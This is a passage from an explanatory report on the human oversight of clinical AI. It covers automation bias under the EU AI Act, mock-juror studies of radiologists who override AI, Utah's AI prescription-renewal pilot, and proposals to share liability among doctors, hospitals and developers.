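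Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object to placing the duty on developers, because the bias arises where people use the system and depends partly on their motivation and on how their employer organises the work. A developer can design a clear screen but can't give a radiologist more time. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer was biased, a regulator has to know what the right decision would have been, which nobody knows for many decisions. Tests with planted errors would avoid this difficulty because the right answer is known in advance.

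Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings about AI errors had small or uncertain effects in the experiments described earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias itself. Article 14 already requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification, such as a face match. Two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anybody acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement and border control. The article has no such rule for a diagnosis.

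Hospitals must themselves assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 26 doesn't define what is necessary. Organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can recognise a wrong output.

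Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to believe it presents a risk, report serious incidents immediately and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But none of the three articles requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch wrong outputs or override correct ones. If the logs record each output, comparing those outputs with clinicians' final decisions could help measure this.

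Technical standards could fill the gap. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated that month. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias. A standard on oversight could, for example, require a test in which clinicians review outputs with known errors.

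Even after August 2028, the rules may not fully apply to every device. The European Commission can limit several requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027. It cannot limit hospitals' duties under Article 26 in this way. Models already on the market when the rules take effect will also be exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys a system in 2027 might therefore use it for years before any of the high-risk duties apply.

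Until July 2026, the Act required developers and users of any AI system to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they only have to support the development of AI literacy, and under the new text they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. The weaker duty is the only one of the three that already applies to clinical AI. A hospital could probably meet it by offering an online course, without checking whether its doctors became better at reviewing AI output. The change may make little difference to patients, since no trial appears to have shown that such courses help clinicians catch more errors.

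### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

American doctors can also face malpractice suits, in which jurors may have to decide whether the doctor met the duty of care to the patient. Few legal precedents involve AI, so researchers have turned to simulated cases. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on two studies by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues.

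The first study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed only in the information about AI.

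| Information about AI in the brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

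The first four figures come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). The last comes from AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI. The pattern was similar in the lung-cancer case, where 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, compared with about 64% or 65% when the AI had missed it too or the radiologist had used no AI.

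The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in every version, but dismissing a correct warning about the bleed added almost 17 percentage points to the share who sided with the patient. This is fairly reasonable, because a correct warning gives the doctor an extra chance to avoid the mistake. However, jurors only hear about the overrides that went wrong, so a radiologist gets no credit in court for the false alarms they correctly dismissed.

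Agreeing with the AI is therefore legally safer. A radiologist who orders another scan because of a false alarm worries the patient and takes up their time, but is unlikely to be sued. If the AI and the radiologist both miss something, jurors seem no harsher than they would be without AI, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance. Bernstein worries that doctors will practise more "defensive medicine", ordering extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

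This pressure mainly discourages doctors from dismissing false alarms. A doctor who notices something the AI missed takes little legal risk by following it up. Whether the pressure harms patients depends on how much a false alarm burdens them. Suppose an AI flags 100 brain scans for bleeding, and half of the flags are wrong. A radiologist who relies on their own reading dismisses 40 of the 50 false alarms and two of the 50 real bleeds. After a colleague is sued, the radiologist dismisses only the clearest cases, 20 false alarms and one real bleed.

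One more patient then gets treatment for a bleed, and 20 more have an unnecessary follow-up scan. That may well be worthwhile, but it may not be if the follow-up is a lung biopsy and the disease is rarely dangerous. Some legal pressure could even help clinicians follow good AI advice, since they ignored a great deal of it in several of the studies described earlier. But a doctor who is afraid of being sued will stop overriding the AI when it is wrong as well as when it is right.

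Information about error rates made participants more lenient. Bernstein thinks people often treat AI as magic that gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist once they know that AI makes mistakes. The effect probably depends on the rate. Dismissing a warning looks reasonable if half of all warnings are false, but if only 5% were false, citing the rate could damage the doctor's defence. A doctor can present an error rate only if somebody has measured it.

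The second study tested whether the order of work affects how people judge a radiologist's liability. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

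In the experiments described earlier, clinicians who recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's output did not make more accurate final decisions. A hospital that required two readings could therefore lower its radiologists' legal risk without catching more errors. The second reading also takes time that radiologists may not have.

Participants in the first study had fewer details than real jurors would, so its percentages are not forecasts of real verdicts. The differences between the versions are more informative because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the versions.

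### Utah's plan to reduce review

In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors are supposed to review less as the system proves reliable. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah can waive rules for promising AI products. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription, or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors if the request needs more attention.

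In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to switch to full automation soon. The planned thresholds described earlier (250 patients, then another 1,000) provide limited evidence of safety. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.24%. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 2.4% and 0.48%. At 0.48%, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make about 480 serious errors.

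The state would therefore have to test the reviewers as well as the software, for example by giving reviewers some invented cases in which the patient's drugs interact dangerously. It would also have to repeat the reviews after any major change to the software.

The pilot has also raised the question of who should decide when a system has proved reliable enough. A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees it. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, said that its members learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of them asked the state to halt the pilot, citing the risk of automatically renewing drugs that can cause side effects or interact with other drugs. A board without doctors may struggle to judge which of these risks a chatbot's questions would miss.

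Federal oversight is uncertain too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it meets the definition of a medical device. Some experts believe Doctronic's chatbot falls under the FDA's authority, but the company considers the service part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

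Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the waiver to giving a medical licence to a non-human. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of training and testing. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

### Whether the clinician alone should be responsible

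In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a product would be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

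The best argument for holding the signing clinician responsible is that often nobody else can stop an error before it reaches the patient. The doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. The developer has never met the patient, and a hospital audit may not happen until a month later. A doctor who faces no consequences also has less reason to read carefully before signing, and hospitals can't easily reward careful reading because they can't observe it. If several parties share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked.

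The best argument for sharing responsibility is that a single doctor sees too few errors to recognise a pattern. Suppose 100 doctors in a hospital each review 20 outputs a week, and one output in 200 is wrong. Each doctor sees an error about once every ten weeks and may take it for an isolated slip. The hospital has ten a week, which could be enough to reveal a common cause. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to track changes in how common a condition is and in the make-up of patient groups. They consider these organisations better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians working under time pressure.

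Doctors also can't correct errors they have no way of seeing. Legal and medical experts warn that a triage system could misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA adds that a doctor may be unable to verify a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If only the doctor is liable in such cases, the people who could fix the system have less reason to do so.

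Developers can sometimes protect themselves by contract. In an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities was not held liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim noted that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts across the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

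Shared responsibility improves safety only if hospitals and developers look for errors, but the review of 12 deployments described earlier found no formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes post-release monitoring that would add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

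The two positions are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls. An AMA issue brief, covered by Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. A doctor might be held responsible for approving a dose that the chart plainly contradicts, a hospital for giving doctors too little time to check, and a developer for a fault that recurs across hospitals.

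Using a product "as intended" is harder to define. The AMA insists that doctors stay in the loop (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*), so products will probably continue to come with instructions to review the output. A court could then decide that a doctor who missed an error had not used the product as intended, and the AMA's proposed protection would not apply. Developers would have good reason to write such instructions as broadly as possible. Lawmakers could prevent this by allowing developers to rely on a doctor's review only if tests show that ordinary clinicians catch the relevant errors in the time they normally have.
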